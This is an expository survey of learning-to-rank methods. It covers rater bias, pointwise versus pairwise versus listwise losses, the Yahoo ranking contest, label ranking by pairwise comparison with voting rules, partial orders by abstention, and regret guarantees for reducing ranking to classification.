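Two raters may mean different things by a 7. Suppose a harsh rater gives A a 7 and B a 5, and a lenient rater gives B a 9 and C an 8. The average ratings are 7 for A, 7 for B and 8 for C, so a regression on the pooled ratings puts C first. But the harsh rater prefers A to B and the lenient rater prefers B to C, which suggests the order A, B, C.

Comparing only ratings from the same rater removes the problem, but regression can also correct for it. Cossock and Zhang add a free constant to the regression for each query, and the same can be done for each rater r:

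minimise the sum of (f(x) + b_r − y)²

Here, scores of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit all four ratings exactly, with constants of 4 for the harsh rater and 8 for the lenient one. A constant corrects for leniency, but correcting for a rater who uses only the middle of the scale also requires a multiplier. If raters stretch different parts of the scale by different amounts, only the order of each rater's ratings is comparable.

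In search, differences in editors' leniency matter less when one editor grades all the pages for a query, since a lenient editor raises all of those grades together. Cossock and Zhang show that sorting by the expected grade is still optimal if editors are also assigned to queries at random and each grade depends only on the query and the page.

Reducing ratings to comparisons discards the size of the gap between them. A perfect page and a bad page produce the same comparison as a perfect page and an excellent one. This can produce the wrong order when pages should be ranked by average grade. If page E gets a higher grade than page D 60% of the time, a learner that sees only comparisons puts E first, even if D has the higher average. Liu describes a partial remedy by Qin and colleagues, who trained a separate RankSVM for each pair of grades, ten for a five-grade scale, and added up their weighted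 scores. This ranked pages significantly better than a single RankSVM.

Training on comparisons also gives queries with long lists more influence. A query with 100 pages has ten times as many grades as a query with 10, but up to 110 times as many pairs (4,950 against 45). Dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs corrects this, and Liu reports that it significantly improved RankSVM.

Some applications need both a good order and meaningful numbers. An online shop that ranks advertisements by expected revenue needs the probability of a click on each one, not just which is more likely to be clicked. Hallman's *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker* describes a system at eBay that combines one model's predicted score for an item with the item's rank from a second model, which is trained on pairs. In live use, the system increased the click rate without reducing revenue.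 *CAIRO* (2026) instead learns the order first, then restores the scale with isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing function from scores to ratings with the smallest squared error. On tabular data, it matched the best tree-based methods.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise training

Research on search engines divides training methods by how many items the loss function considers at once:

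| Training | What each term of the loss depends on | Examples | Learned function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One item's score and grade | Least squares, PRank | Score |
| Pairwise | Two items from the same list | RankSVM, RankNet | Usually a score |
| Listwise | All the items in a list | ListNet, ListMLE | Usually a score |

"Pairwise" here usually describes the loss, not the learned function. Liu's definition of the pairwise approach allows any function of two documents, but he notes that most pairwise algorithms use a score for simplicity. The method of Cohen and colleagues instead learns a function of two documents directly.

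ListMLE is a simple example of a listwise loss. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best item, then of the best remaining item, and so on. If the correct order is A, B, C, its probability is

P = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + e^(s_C)) × e^(s_B) / (e^(s_B) + e^(s_C))

and the loss is −ln P. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give P = 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. With only two items, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

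LambdaRank is harder to classify because it uses pairs but weights each pair by how much swapping its two pages would change a measure of the whole list. Mistakes near the top therefore count more.

### The Yahoo Learning to Rank Challenge

Early comparisons of these methods used small public datasets, some with only 50 to 106 queries, and the results did not always hold for real search engines. On one such dataset, the listwise method SoftRank beat least squares by 15.8%, but on a search company's internal data the two did equally well. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) cites this result as a reason for releasing data from Yahoo's search engine and holding a public contest in 2010.

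The data covered 36,251 queries and about 883,000 graded pages from two countries, with 700 features. The main track, which 363 teams entered, used only the American data, with 19,944 queries for training and 6,983 for the final test.

The organisers reported two measures, NDCG and expected reciprocal rank (ERR), and used ERR to decide the winner. NDCG is the DCG of the first ten results, with 2^y − 1 in place of the grade y, divided by the highest DCG possible for that query. ERR models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfactory page. A page with grade y satisfies the user with probability (2^y − 1)/16, which is 15/16 for a perfect page (grade 4) and 3/16 for a good one (grade 2). ERR is the average of 1 divided by the position where the user stops, counting 0 if no page satisfies the user. A perfect page followed by a good one scores 15/16 + ½ × 1/16 × 3/16 ≈ 0.94,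 and the reverse order scores 0.57.

| Method | Training | ERR | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single text-matching feature | None in the contest | 0.429 | 0.732 |
| RankSVM with a linear score | Pairwise | 0.437 | 0.759 |
| Boosted regression trees | Pointwise | 0.462 | 0.790 |
| Winning entry | Mostly LambdaRank-style | 0.469 | Not reported |

The regression trees could represent far more complicated functions than RankSVM's linear score, so the large difference in performance between them does not show that regression is the better way to train.

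The winning team, led by RankNet's co-inventor Christopher Burges, combined 12 models, including eight sets of boosted trees trained in the manner of LambdaRank. The combined model's ERR was only 1.4% higher than that of ordinary regression trees, and some of that gain may have come from combining models. The runners-up used random forests and regression, and did not score significantly lower than the winner (p = 0.26). In the second track, which had much less local training data, a pairwise method narrowly beat a pointwise classifier, though again not significantly (p = 0.71). Chapelle and Chang describe no leading entry that used a purely listwise loss like ListMLE's, so the contest provides little evidence about such losses.

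Chapelle and Chang had expected specialised ranking methods to do much better than regression. They suggest that some published improvements were due to chance on small datasets and that others depended on using linear scores. A linear score cannot fit all the grades, so the loss determines which errors it makes. A large collection of trees can fit the grades closely enough that the choice of loss matters much less.

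Regression succeeded on ERR even though no guarantee like Cossock and Zhang's holds for that measure. *On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with the query "jaguar". Suppose 55% of users want cars, 45% want the animal, and the results are two equally good car pages and one animal page. The best ERR, 0.74, comes from putting the animal page between the car pages, so that everyone soon finds something useful. But both car pages have a higher expected grade than the animal page, so regression puts the animal page last, which gives an ERR of 0.67.

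Switching to a pairwise loss does not solve this. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that whenever minimising some convex loss would produce the best ranking given unlimited data, so would least-squares regression on suitable targets. RankSVM, RankBoost and RankNet all use losses that are convex in the scores, so any general advantage they have over well-chosen regression must come from learning more from limited data or making better use of a restricted class of scores.

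## One classifier for each pair of labels, 2003 to 2010

Constraint classification gives each label a score and trains all the scores together. In *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (2003), Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier instead train a separate two-class model for each pair of labels, which makes m(m−1)/2 models for m labels. Each model predicts a single preference, such as whether a voter prefers candidate 2 to candidate 5, and a vote among the models then produces the ranking. Pairwise decomposition was already common in ordinary classification, under names such as "round robin" and "one-against-one", and the paper extended it to rankings. Hüllermeier and colleagues call the result ranking by pairwise comparison.

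### From comparisons to votes

Hüllermeier and colleagues explain the method with a small dataset. Each example has three yes-or-no features and some known preferences among the labels a, b and c:

| Features | Known preferences |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | a over b, b over c |
| (1, 1, 0) | a over b, c over b |
| (1, 0, 1) | b over a |
| (1, 0, 0) | b over a, a over c |
| (0, 0, 0) | c over a |
| (0, 1, 0) | c over b, c over a |
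| (0, 1, 1) | a over c |

Each preference becomes a training example for exactly one of the three classifiers. Each classifier trains only on examples with a known preference between its two labels, so no example needs a complete ranking.

| Pair | Examples preferring the first label | Examples preferring the second | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) | a if the second feature is 1, otherwise b |
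| b, c | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) | b if the third feature is 1, otherwise c |
| a, c | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) | a if the first or third feature is 1, otherwise c |

For a new example with features (0, 0, 1), the rules predict b over a, b over c, and a over c. Label b gets two votes, a gets one and c gets none, so the ranking is b, a, c. (The paper's figure prints a, b, c, which contradicts its own rule for a and b.)

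The rules fit all 11 training preferences, but they can still contradict each other. For (1, 0, 0) they predict b over a, a over c, and c over b. This is a cycle, so each label gets one vote. The 2003 version breaks such ties in favour of the label that most often comes first in the training data, and breaks any remaining ties at random.

Later versions use weighted votes. A classifier such as logistic regression outputs a number R(i, j) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that label i is preferred to label j. Setting R(j, i) = 1 − R(i, j) makes the predictions antisymmetric. The votes for label i are then

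S(i) = the sum of R(i, j) over all other labels j

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's *ECML/PKDD-2010 Tutorial on Preference Learning* has an example with four labels:

| | Votes | over B | over A | over D | over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.3 | | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A | 1.5 | 0.3 | | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| D | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |

The ranking is B, A, D, C. Under yes-or-no voting, D would have finished above A, with two votes to A's one. Weighted votes put A ahead because A does better than D against both B and C, which outweighs D's narrow win over A.

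### Why summed votes suit the Spearman distance

Two people with the same features may have different preferences, so each input x has a probability distribution over rankings. The best prediction is the ranking with the smallest expected distance from a ranking drawn from that distribution. Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that weighted voting finds this ranking for the Spearman distance if every R(i, j) equals the true probability that i is ranked above j.

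A label's position in a ranking is 1 plus the number of labels above it. The expected position of label i is therefore 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other label is above it. This expected position equals m − S(i), so sorting labels by votes gives the same ranking as sorting them by expected position.

If the prediction puts label i at position q_i, and the label's actual position has mean s_i and variance v_i, the expected squared difference between the two positions is v_i + (q_i − s_i)². Since v_i does not depend on the prediction, the best prediction minimises the sum of (q_i − s_i)² over the labels. If s_i < s_j but q_i > q_j, swapping labels i and j in the prediction reduces this sum by 2(q_i − q_j)(s_j − s_i), which is positive. The best prediction therefore sorts the labels by expected position.

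The proof works for any distribution over rankings, but it makes the strong assumption that the classifiers output correct probabilities. Hüllermeier and colleagues concede that this will hold only approximately in practice.

### The Borda count and the Kendall distance

Weighted voting is closely related to the Borda count, an election rule that gives each voter's last choice 0 points, the next-to-last 1 point, and so on up to m − 1 for the first choice. If R(i, j) is the share of voters who rank i above j, the Borda count gives label i an average of S(i) points per voter.

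Suppose R(1, 2) = R(1, 3) = 0.51 and R(2, 3) = 0.95. These values fit 100 voters, of whom 51 rank the labels 1, 2, 3, another 44 rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 5 rank them 3, 2, 1. Label 1 wins both its comparisons and is the first choice of a majority. But its Borda score is only 102, while label 2 scores 144 and label 3 scores 54. The Borda order is 2, 1, 3, which none of the voters chose.

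An election rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion if it always elects a candidate that wins all its pairwise comparisons. The Borda count fails this criterion, and so does ranking by pairwise comparison with summed votes. In *Ranking by Pairwise Comparison*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz give an example in which the first of three labels beats each of the others with probability 0.6, and the second beats the third with probability 0.9. The summed votes are 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, so the second label ranks first even though the first label wins both its comparisons.

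Whether this is a fault depends on the distance measure. The expected Kendall distance of an order is the sum of R(j, i) over all pairs in which the order puts i above j. Here are both expected distances for the 100 voters:

| Predicted order | Expected Kendall distance | Expected Spearman distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.03 | 3.04 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1.05 | 2.20 |

The majority's order is slightly better by Kendall distance, but the Borda order is clearly better by Spearman distance, because the 49 voters who don't put label 1 first all put it last, two places below first.

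Both distances depend on the same pairwise probabilities, so a designer can switch from one to the other by changing only the aggregation step, without retraining any classifier. This step is a sum and a sort for the Spearman distance, but for the Kendall distance it is the NP-hard problem that Cohen and colleagues faced. Hüllermeier and colleagues consider this less serious in label ranking, where the number of labels is usually small. Five labels, for example, have only 120 possible orders.

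A third aggregation step suits searches for a single correct label. A mechanic who tests possible causes of a fault one by one cares only about how many wrong causes come before the right one. In *Learning Label Preferences*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz treat R(i, j) as the probability that i is the cause, given that either i or j is. They solve a set of linear equations for each label's overall probability, put the most probable label first, delete it, and solve the smaller set for the next. Deleting a label only requires dropping its row and column from the table of predictions, whereas a single multi-class model might need retraining after each failed guess.

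No aggregation step can always find the single most probable ranking because, as Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz point out, splitting rankings into pairs loses the information needed to find it. If half of a group ranks three labels 1, 2, 3 and the other half ranks them 3, 2, 1, all the pairwise probabilities are 0.5. They are also 0.5 if the halves rank the labels 2, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 2.

Summed votes also give each label a number to sort by, so the final ranking is always transitive. But these numbers are not fixed utilities, because the order of two labels can depend on a third, as in the method of Cohen and colleagues. In the election above, removing label 3 puts label 1 ahead of label 2 by 51 votes to 49.

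### When classifiers make mistakes

In practice the probabilities contain errors, which the aggregation step can correct or spread. In *Comparison of Ranking Procedures in Pairwise Preference Learning*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz give an example in which the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Five classifiers are right, with probabilities of 0.8 or 0.9, but the classifier for labels 1 and 4 gives label 4 a probability of 0.9. Labels 1 to 4 receive 1.8, 1.9, 1.2 and 1.1 votes, so the mistake moves label 2 into first place. The order with the least total disagreement is still the correct one, because overruling the wrong classifier removes every cycle.

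They then simulated classifiers of varying quality for five labels, with 100,000 trials for each of 20 settings. They scored the predictions with a rescaled square root of the Spearman distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a reversed one. Voting had the lowest average error in 14 settings, and minimum disagreement had the lowest in the other six, where the classifiers were strong. In one of those six, the errors were 0.001 for minimum disagreement and 0.022 for voting. With weaker classifiers the differences were small, for example 0.541 for voting and 0.550 for minimum disagreement. Minimum disagreement could have a lower error than voting on a Spearman measure because the simulated outputs were not correct probabilities, so the theorem did not apply.

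Another possible improvement is to trust good classifiers more. Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy (2009), in *Combining Predictions in Pairwise Classification*, estimate a strength α for each classifier from its past errors and replace its output s with 1/(1 + e^(α(1 − 2s))). An output of 0.7 becomes 0.98 if α is 10, but 0.60 if α is 1. Under certain assumptions, including independent classifiers, this adjustment gives the best possible prediction of the top label. In experiments it beat ordinary weighted voting by a very small margin and lost that advantage when its assumptions were badly wrong.

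### A weak form of transitivity

True pairwise probabilities cannot take just any values. If 90 voters out of 100 rank a above b, and 80 rank b above c, then at least 70 do both, and those 70 must rank a above c. In general,

R(i, k) ≥ R(i, j) + R(j, k) − 1

This condition is much weaker than those that scores impose. If R(a, b) is 0.9 and R(b, c) is 0.8, it requires R(a, c) to be at least 0.7. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.9, and the Bradley–Terry model requires exactly 36/37, or about 0.97. The weaker condition even allows some cycles. If three voters rank the labels a, b, c, then b, c, a, and then c, a, b, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 2/3, and the condition holds with equality.

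Separately trained classifiers need not satisfy even this condition. The yes-or-no rules for the small dataset violate it at (1, 0, 0), where R(b, a) and R(a, c) are both 1 but R(b, c) is 0. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore concede that training the classifiers independently is "not fully legitimate". In their experience, violations are uncommon, and the aggregation step still returns a proper ranking when they occur.

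### Training cost and storage

Training 45 classifiers for ten labels sounds more expensive than training ten scores, but it can be cheaper. Let n be the number of training examples, d the average number of known preferences per example, and n^a the time a learner needs for n examples. The training sets of all the classifiers contain dn preferences in total, and none contains more than n. A classifier with n_ij examples takes n_ij^a steps, which is at most n_ij × n^(a−1). Adding these up gives a total of at most

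dn × n^(a−1) = d·n^a

Constraint classification uses one training set, with a positive and a negative example for each preference, so training takes (2dn)^a steps. For complete rankings of ten labels, d is 45. If a is 2, pairwise comparison takes at most 45n² steps and constraint classification takes 8,100n². If a is 1, pairwise comparison is faster only by a factor of two.

This comparison also doesn't account for the examples being m times as long in constraint classification. In 2003, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier had allowed for this by treating m times as many features like m times as many examples, which raises the estimate to (mdn)^a. Neither estimate applies to the perceptron version of constraint classification, whose running time depends on how many passes through the data it needs.

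Pairwise comparison takes more storage than utility scores. With linear models, it needs one weight vector for each pair of labels, so the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of labels, while scores need only one vector for each label. For 100 labels, that is 4,950 vectors instead of 100. Prediction also takes longer because every classifier has to run.

### The 2008 contest

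Hüllermeier and colleagues compared their method, ranking by pairwise comparison, with two methods that learn a score for each label, constraint classification and log-linear models. The log-linear models, by Ofer Dekel and colleagues, use essentially the same linear scores as constraint classification but fit them by boosting. Every method used linear models to make the comparison fair. Ranking by pairwise comparison used logistic regression and weighted votes. Constraint classification had three versions, one each with a perceptron, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

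Five of the ten datasets came from yeast genetics. Each example was one of 2,465 genes, described by 24 features, and the labels were the times at which an experiment had measured the gene's activity. The task was to rank the times from highest to lowest activity. The other five were standard classification datasets. The experimenters created rankings for these by training a naive Bayes classifier on each and sorting the classes for each example by predicted probability.

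The next table gives the rescaled Kendall value, averaged over five repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Random guessing would score about 0. "CC" stands for constraint classification.

| Dataset | Labels | Pairwise comparison | CC, perceptron | CC, logistic | CC, support vector | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | **0.885** | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.818 |
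| Wine | 3 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.755 | 0.932 | **0.942** |
| Glass | 6 | **0.882** | 0.846 | 0.834 | 0.820 | 0.817 |
| Vowel | 11 | **0.647** | 0.623 | 0.583 | 0.594 | 0.601 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 0.854 | **0.855** | 0.830 | 0.817 | 0.770 |
| Yeast: spo | 11 | **0.140** | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.132 |
| Yeast: heat | 6 | 0.125 | **0.126** | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| Yeast: dtt | 4 | 0.174 | **0.180** | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
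| Yeast: cold | 4 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.196 | 0.193 | 0.209 |
| Yeast: diau | 7 | **0.332** | 0.330 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 0.321 |

On the yeast data, pairwise comparison and the perceptron were about equally accurate. Their scores never differed by more than 0.006, while results varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 from one test to another. All the methods predicted the yeast rankings poorly. Pairwise comparison had a clearer lead on iris, glass and vowel. On vowel, it also put the correct class first 51% of the time, compared with 43% for the perceptron.

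The logistic versions give the cleanest test of the two representations because they used the same learner on the same comparisons. One trained a predicate for each pair of labels, and the other trained a score for each label. The predicates did better on all ten datasets, though by only 0.001 on the heat data. The true rankings all came from sorting probabilities or measurements, and a likely explanation is that these numbers were not linear functions of the features. Separate linear boundaries for each pair can approximate such rankings more flexibly than one linear score per label. Scores can't represent cycles, but that doesn't explain the result, because rankings made by sorting numbers have no cycles.

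The next table gives the rescaled Spearman values and the training times in seconds for the three fastest methods:

| Dataset | Spearman: pairwise | Spearman: perceptron | Spearman: log-linear | Time: pairwise | Time: perceptron | Time: log-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.910 | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Wine | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.956 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Glass | 0.918 | 0.889 | 0.859 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 1.5 |
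| Vowel | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.93 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Vehicle | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.820 | 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Yeast: spo | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.167 | 11.0 | 343.5 | 61.8 |
| Yeast: heat | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.155 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 16.6 |
| Yeast: dtt | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.193 | 1.2 | 19.6 | 2.5 |
| Yeast: cold | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.251 | 1.2 | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Yeast: diau | 0.422 | 0.418 | 0.406 | 4.3 | 84.0 | 27.4 |

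Pairwise comparison beat the perceptron on six datasets by the Kendall measure but on only four by the Spearman measure, with two ties. One might have expected it to do relatively better on the Spearman measure, because weighted voting is designed to minimize the Spearman distance, while the training of the other methods is closer to the Kendall distance.

Pairwise comparison's advantage in training time was much larger. It was the fastest method on every dataset except wine, and on the spo data it was about 31 times as fast as the perceptron. The support vector version of constraint classification took almost five hours on vowel and more than seven days on spo. The experimenters left out three more yeast experiments, which had even more labels, because constraint classification would have taken too long. Pairwise comparison was slower at making predictions, but its slowest test run took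 less than a tenth of a second.

### Missing preferences

Complete rankings are rare in practice, so Hüllermeier and colleagues also trained the methods on incomplete ones. They deleted each label from each training ranking with probability p. A comparison remains only if both its labels remain, so deleting half the labels removes about three quarters of the comparisons. All three methods handled the missing labels well, but the log-linear models lost the least accuracy and pairwise comparison the most. Hüllermeier and colleagues attribute the difference to flexibility. A model with many separate classifiers can fit more complicated preferences, but it needs more data.

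Which comparisons are missing also matters. In 2003, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier had tested their method on simulated agents that ranked actions by expected utility. With 20 actions, a complete ranking contains 190 comparisons, and an agent's first choice alone reveals 19 of them. Training on those 19 instead of all 190 raised the share of wrong first choices only from 24.0% to 26.4%, but lowered the rescaled Spearman value from 0.966 to 0.697. Leaving out only those 19 kept the Spearman value at 0.966 but raised the share of wrong first choices to 32.3%. By contrast, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier could drop about half of the comparisons at random and still get reasonable rankings.

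The agents' expected utilities were linear functions of the features, so one linear score per action could have represented every ranking exactly. The experiment didn't include a method that learns scores, so it doesn't show whether the pairwise method would have done as well as one.

### Partial orders by abstention

Sorting by a score always produces a complete order, apart from exact ties, even when the evidence for some pairs is weak. *Predicting Partial Orders* (Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues, 2010) lets the learner abstain on such pairs. The result is a partial order, which is transitive but leaves some pairs incomparable.

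Their method starts from a number P(a, b) for each pair, which measures the support for ranking a above b. It keeps only the preferences whose P(a, b) is at least some threshold, and adds any that follow by transitivity. It uses the lowest threshold that leaves no cycle, because that keeps as many preferences as possible. A more cautious user can raise the threshold further.

In the tutorial's example with four labels, a threshold of 0.6 keeps all six preferences and gives the complete order B, D, A, C. At 0.7 the method drops the preference for D over A, so it predicts that B comes first and C last but abstains on the order of A and D. In the cycle with three voters, every preference has a support of 2/3. Any threshold that keeps one of them keeps the whole cycle, so the method must abstain on all three pairs.

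The numbers P(a, b) can come directly from pairwise classifiers. Cheng and colleagues instead trained ten models on random resamples of the data and used the share of models that ranked a above b. This works with any ranking method, including one that learns scores. With a threshold of 1, the prediction includes only preferences on which all ten models agree. This is the same rule as preferring a to b only when every utility function in a family gives a the higher score.

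They measured correctness as the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered ones, divided by the number of pairs the learner did order. Completeness is the share of all pairs that it ordered. For label ranking they used pairwise comparison with logistic regression as the underlying method:

| Dataset | Correctness without abstention | Correctness with abstention | Completeness |
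|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.885 | 0.910 | 0.991 |
| Wine | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
| Glass | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.990 |
| Vowel | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.988 |
| Vehicle | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.992 |
| Authorship | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.989 |
| Pendigits | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Segment | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.998 |

Correctness improved on all eight datasets, but abstention can't explain the whole improvement. Leaving out 1% of pairs can raise correctness by at most about 0.02, even if every omitted pair would have been wrong. The gains on iris and authorship were larger than that. Some of the gain probably came from combining models, because the figures without abstention for the first five datasets are the same as in the 2008 contest, which used one model instead of ten.

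Abstention mattered more when Cheng and colleagues ranked items from two classes, using logistic regression to score them. On a set of sonar signals, the learner abstained on 42% of the relevant pairs, and correctness rose from 0.575 to 0.684.

A single score can produce some partial orders if it has a threshold, as in the example of the coffee cups. *Label Ranking with Partial Abstention Based on Thresholded Probabilistic Models* (Cheng, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) applies this idea to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to whole rankings. Requiring a minimum probability for each preference in that model is equivalent to requiring a minimum gap between the two scores. The paper proves that the resulting predictions are proper partial orders.

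A score with one fixed threshold t still cannot represent some partial orders. Suppose a is above b, c is above d, and all other pairs are incomparable. Then U(a) − U(b) and U(c) − U(d) are both at least t, so their sum is at least 2t. But U(a) − U(d) and U(c) − U(b) have the same sum, so at least one of them is also at least t, and the score ranks a above d or c above b. Pairwise predicates can represent this partial order directly by keeping the two preferences and abstaining on the other four pairs.

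## Error guarantees for rankings built from a pair classifier, 2007 to 2009

In Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's examples, one wrong classifier could put the wrong label first. *Robust Reductions from Ranking to Classification* (Balcan, Bansal and colleagues, 2007) proved a limit on how much such mistakes can worsen a ranking.

The proof concerns lists of pages with two grades, such as relevant and irrelevant. A pair is mixed if its two pages have different grades. The loss of a ranking is the share of mixed pairs in which the irrelevant page comes first. One minus this loss is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure in statistics. The classifier predicts which page in a mixed pair is relevant, and its loss is the share of mixed pairs it gets wrong.

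Some loss is unavoidable if editors disagree about the same page, and regret excludes that loss. The regret of a classifier is its loss minus the lowest loss any classifier could achieve, and the regret of a ranking method is its loss minus the lowest loss any ranking could achieve. If the trained classifier gets 25% of mixed pairs wrong and the best possible one gets 20% wrong, the classifier's regret r is 5 percentage points.

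### Sorting by number of wins

The method of Balcan and colleagues compares every pair of pages and sorts the pages by number of wins, the yes-or-no version of weighted voting. The ranking's regret is at most 2r, or 10% in the example. The greedy algorithm's factor-of-two guarantee is much weaker here. Balcan and colleagues estimate that it limits the ranking loss only to about 1/2 plus the classifier's loss, while a random order has an average loss of 1/2.

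For a single list with known grades, the theorem means that if the classifier gets f mixed pairs wrong, the ranking gets at most 2f wrong. The proof for sorting by wins is long, but a short argument gives the same limit for the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts:

1. Let a and b be the smallest numbers of verdicts that any order must contradict among the relevant pages and among the irrelevant pages.
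2. An order that puts all relevant pages first, with each group in its best internal order, contradicts a + b + f verdicts.
3. The order with the fewest contradictions has at most a + b + f. At least a + b of them lie within the groups, so at most f concern mixed pairs.
4. When this order gets a mixed pair wrong, it either contradicts a correct verdict or follows a wrong one. Each happens at most f times, so the total is at most 2f.

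Finding that order is NP-hard, but sorting by wins has the same guarantee and needs only n(n−1)/2 calls to the classifier for n pages.

The result also extends to noisy grades. Suppose 90% of editors mark page A as relevant, 60% mark B and 20% mark C. Before dividing by the number of mixed pairs, placing C above A instead of below it adds 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to the loss, which is the sum of the increases from misordering A and B (0.3) and B and C (0.4). Balcan and colleagues show that these increases still add up after the division. The regret of a ranking therefore splits into contributions from the n − 1 places where the best order can be cut in two. At each cut, the pages above count as relevant and those below as irrelevant, and the 2f limit applies.

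This also means that for any single list with two grades, a score could represent the best ranking. The guarantee limits how much the classifier's mistakes can harm the ranking, but it is not evidence that a predicate captures preferences a score would miss.

### QuickSort with random pivots

Ailon and Mohri (2007), in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, removed the factor of two by using QuickSort, a standard sorting algorithm. QuickSort picks a random item as the pivot and compares every other item with it. Items that beat the pivot go to its left and the rest go to its right. It then sorts each side in the same way.

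Suppose the classifier prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and only A is relevant. The classifier gets one of the two mixed pairs right (A over B) and the other wrong (C over A). QuickSort has three possible results:

| Pivot | Order | Contradicted verdict | Mixed pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C, A, B | B over C | 1 of 2 |
| B | A, B, C | C over A | 0 of 2 |
| C | B, C, A | A over B | 2 of 2 |

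Whichever item is the pivot, the resulting ranking reverses exactly one of the classifier's pairwise predictions, and each prediction is equally likely to be reversed. The average loss is 1/2, the same as the classifier's.

Ailon and Mohri prove that this equality holds for any list with two grades. QuickSort orders two items directly if one of them becomes the pivot while both are in the same group, and the order then follows the classifier. Otherwise a third item becomes the pivot and separates them. Each of the three items was equally likely to be that pivot. If the classifier's verdicts on the three contain no cycle, the resulting order still agrees with the classifier. If they form a cycle, the order contradicts the verdict on the separated pair, and each of the three verdicts is equally likely to be reversed. These reversals add no mistakes on average, because reversing the whole cycle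 would leave the number of wrong verdicts unchanged. This is because a cycle goes from relevant to irrelevant items as often as from irrelevant to relevant ones. A longer check of cases shows that the expected regret is at most r.

With more than two grades, reversing a cycle can add mistakes. If the true order is A, B, C, the cycle above contains one wrong verdict, but its reverse contains two. QuickSort then makes 4/3 mistakes on average, while the classifier makes one. Ailon and Mohri prove that the expected loss at most doubles in such cases, but they have no corresponding result for regret. Balcan and colleagues extend their 2r bound to several grades, provided each misordered pair counts in proportion to the difference between the two items' grades.

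The same analysis bounds how much the ranking disagrees with the predicate, which the greedy algorithm's guarantee did not. QuickSort's expected disagreement is at most three times the smallest possible. Ailon had already proved this result with other colleagues.

QuickSort also calls the classifier far fewer times, O(n log n) on average, even when the verdicts contain cycles. An item's chance of landing left of a random pivot depends on its share of wins. Wins and losses balance over the whole list, so each side receives (n−1)/2 items on average. If only the top k items matter, the algorithm can skip any group that lies entirely below them, which reduces the expected number of calls to O(k log k + n).

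### Why a fixed rule cannot do better than 2r

A deterministic method always puts the same item last when given the cycle of A, B and C. Suppose that item is the only relevant one. The ranking then gets both mixed pairs wrong. The classifier gets only one wrong, because every item in the cycle wins one comparison and loses one. The ranking's loss is therefore twice the classifier's, and since the grades are fixed, the same holds for regret.

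Random pivots avoid this because no single item is always last, but the guarantee covers only the average error. In the cycle, a third of runs get everything wrong. Ailon and Mohri (2010), in *Preference-based learning to rank*, give the example of a classifier with an error rate of 25% and almost no unavoidable error. For this classifier, the deterministic guarantee allows a ranking error of 50%, which is no better than a random order, while QuickSort's expected error is at most 25%. A particular QuickSort run may still reach 50%, and they leave open how often this happens.

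### Conditions on the guarantees

To bound QuickSort's regret, Ailon and Mohri assumed in 2007 that when two items appear together, the comparison between their grades does not depend on the other items in the list. Without this assumption, the better of the two could change from list to list, and no predicate given only those two items could be right every time. A single item's grade may still depend on the others, since a satisfactory option can seem unsatisfactory beside a better one. Balcan and colleagues avoid the assumption by giving the classifier the whole list as an extra input.

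Balcan and colleagues divide the number of mistakes by the number of mixed pairs, while Ailon and Mohri's 2007 paper divides it by the number of all pairs. In a list of ten pages with one relevant page, a mistake adds 1/9 to the loss by the first measure and 1/45 by the second. With five relevant pages, it adds 1/25 and 1/45. For one list with fixed grades, the choice of divisor only rescales the losses of the ranking and the classifier equally, so the loss bound holds either way. When grades vary, however, the amount a mistake adds by the first measure depends on the grades of other pages, and the independence assumption is no longer enough for the regret bound. The 2010 paper divides by the number of mixed pairs and drops the assumption, but it measures regret against the best ranking and the best predicate for each list separately.

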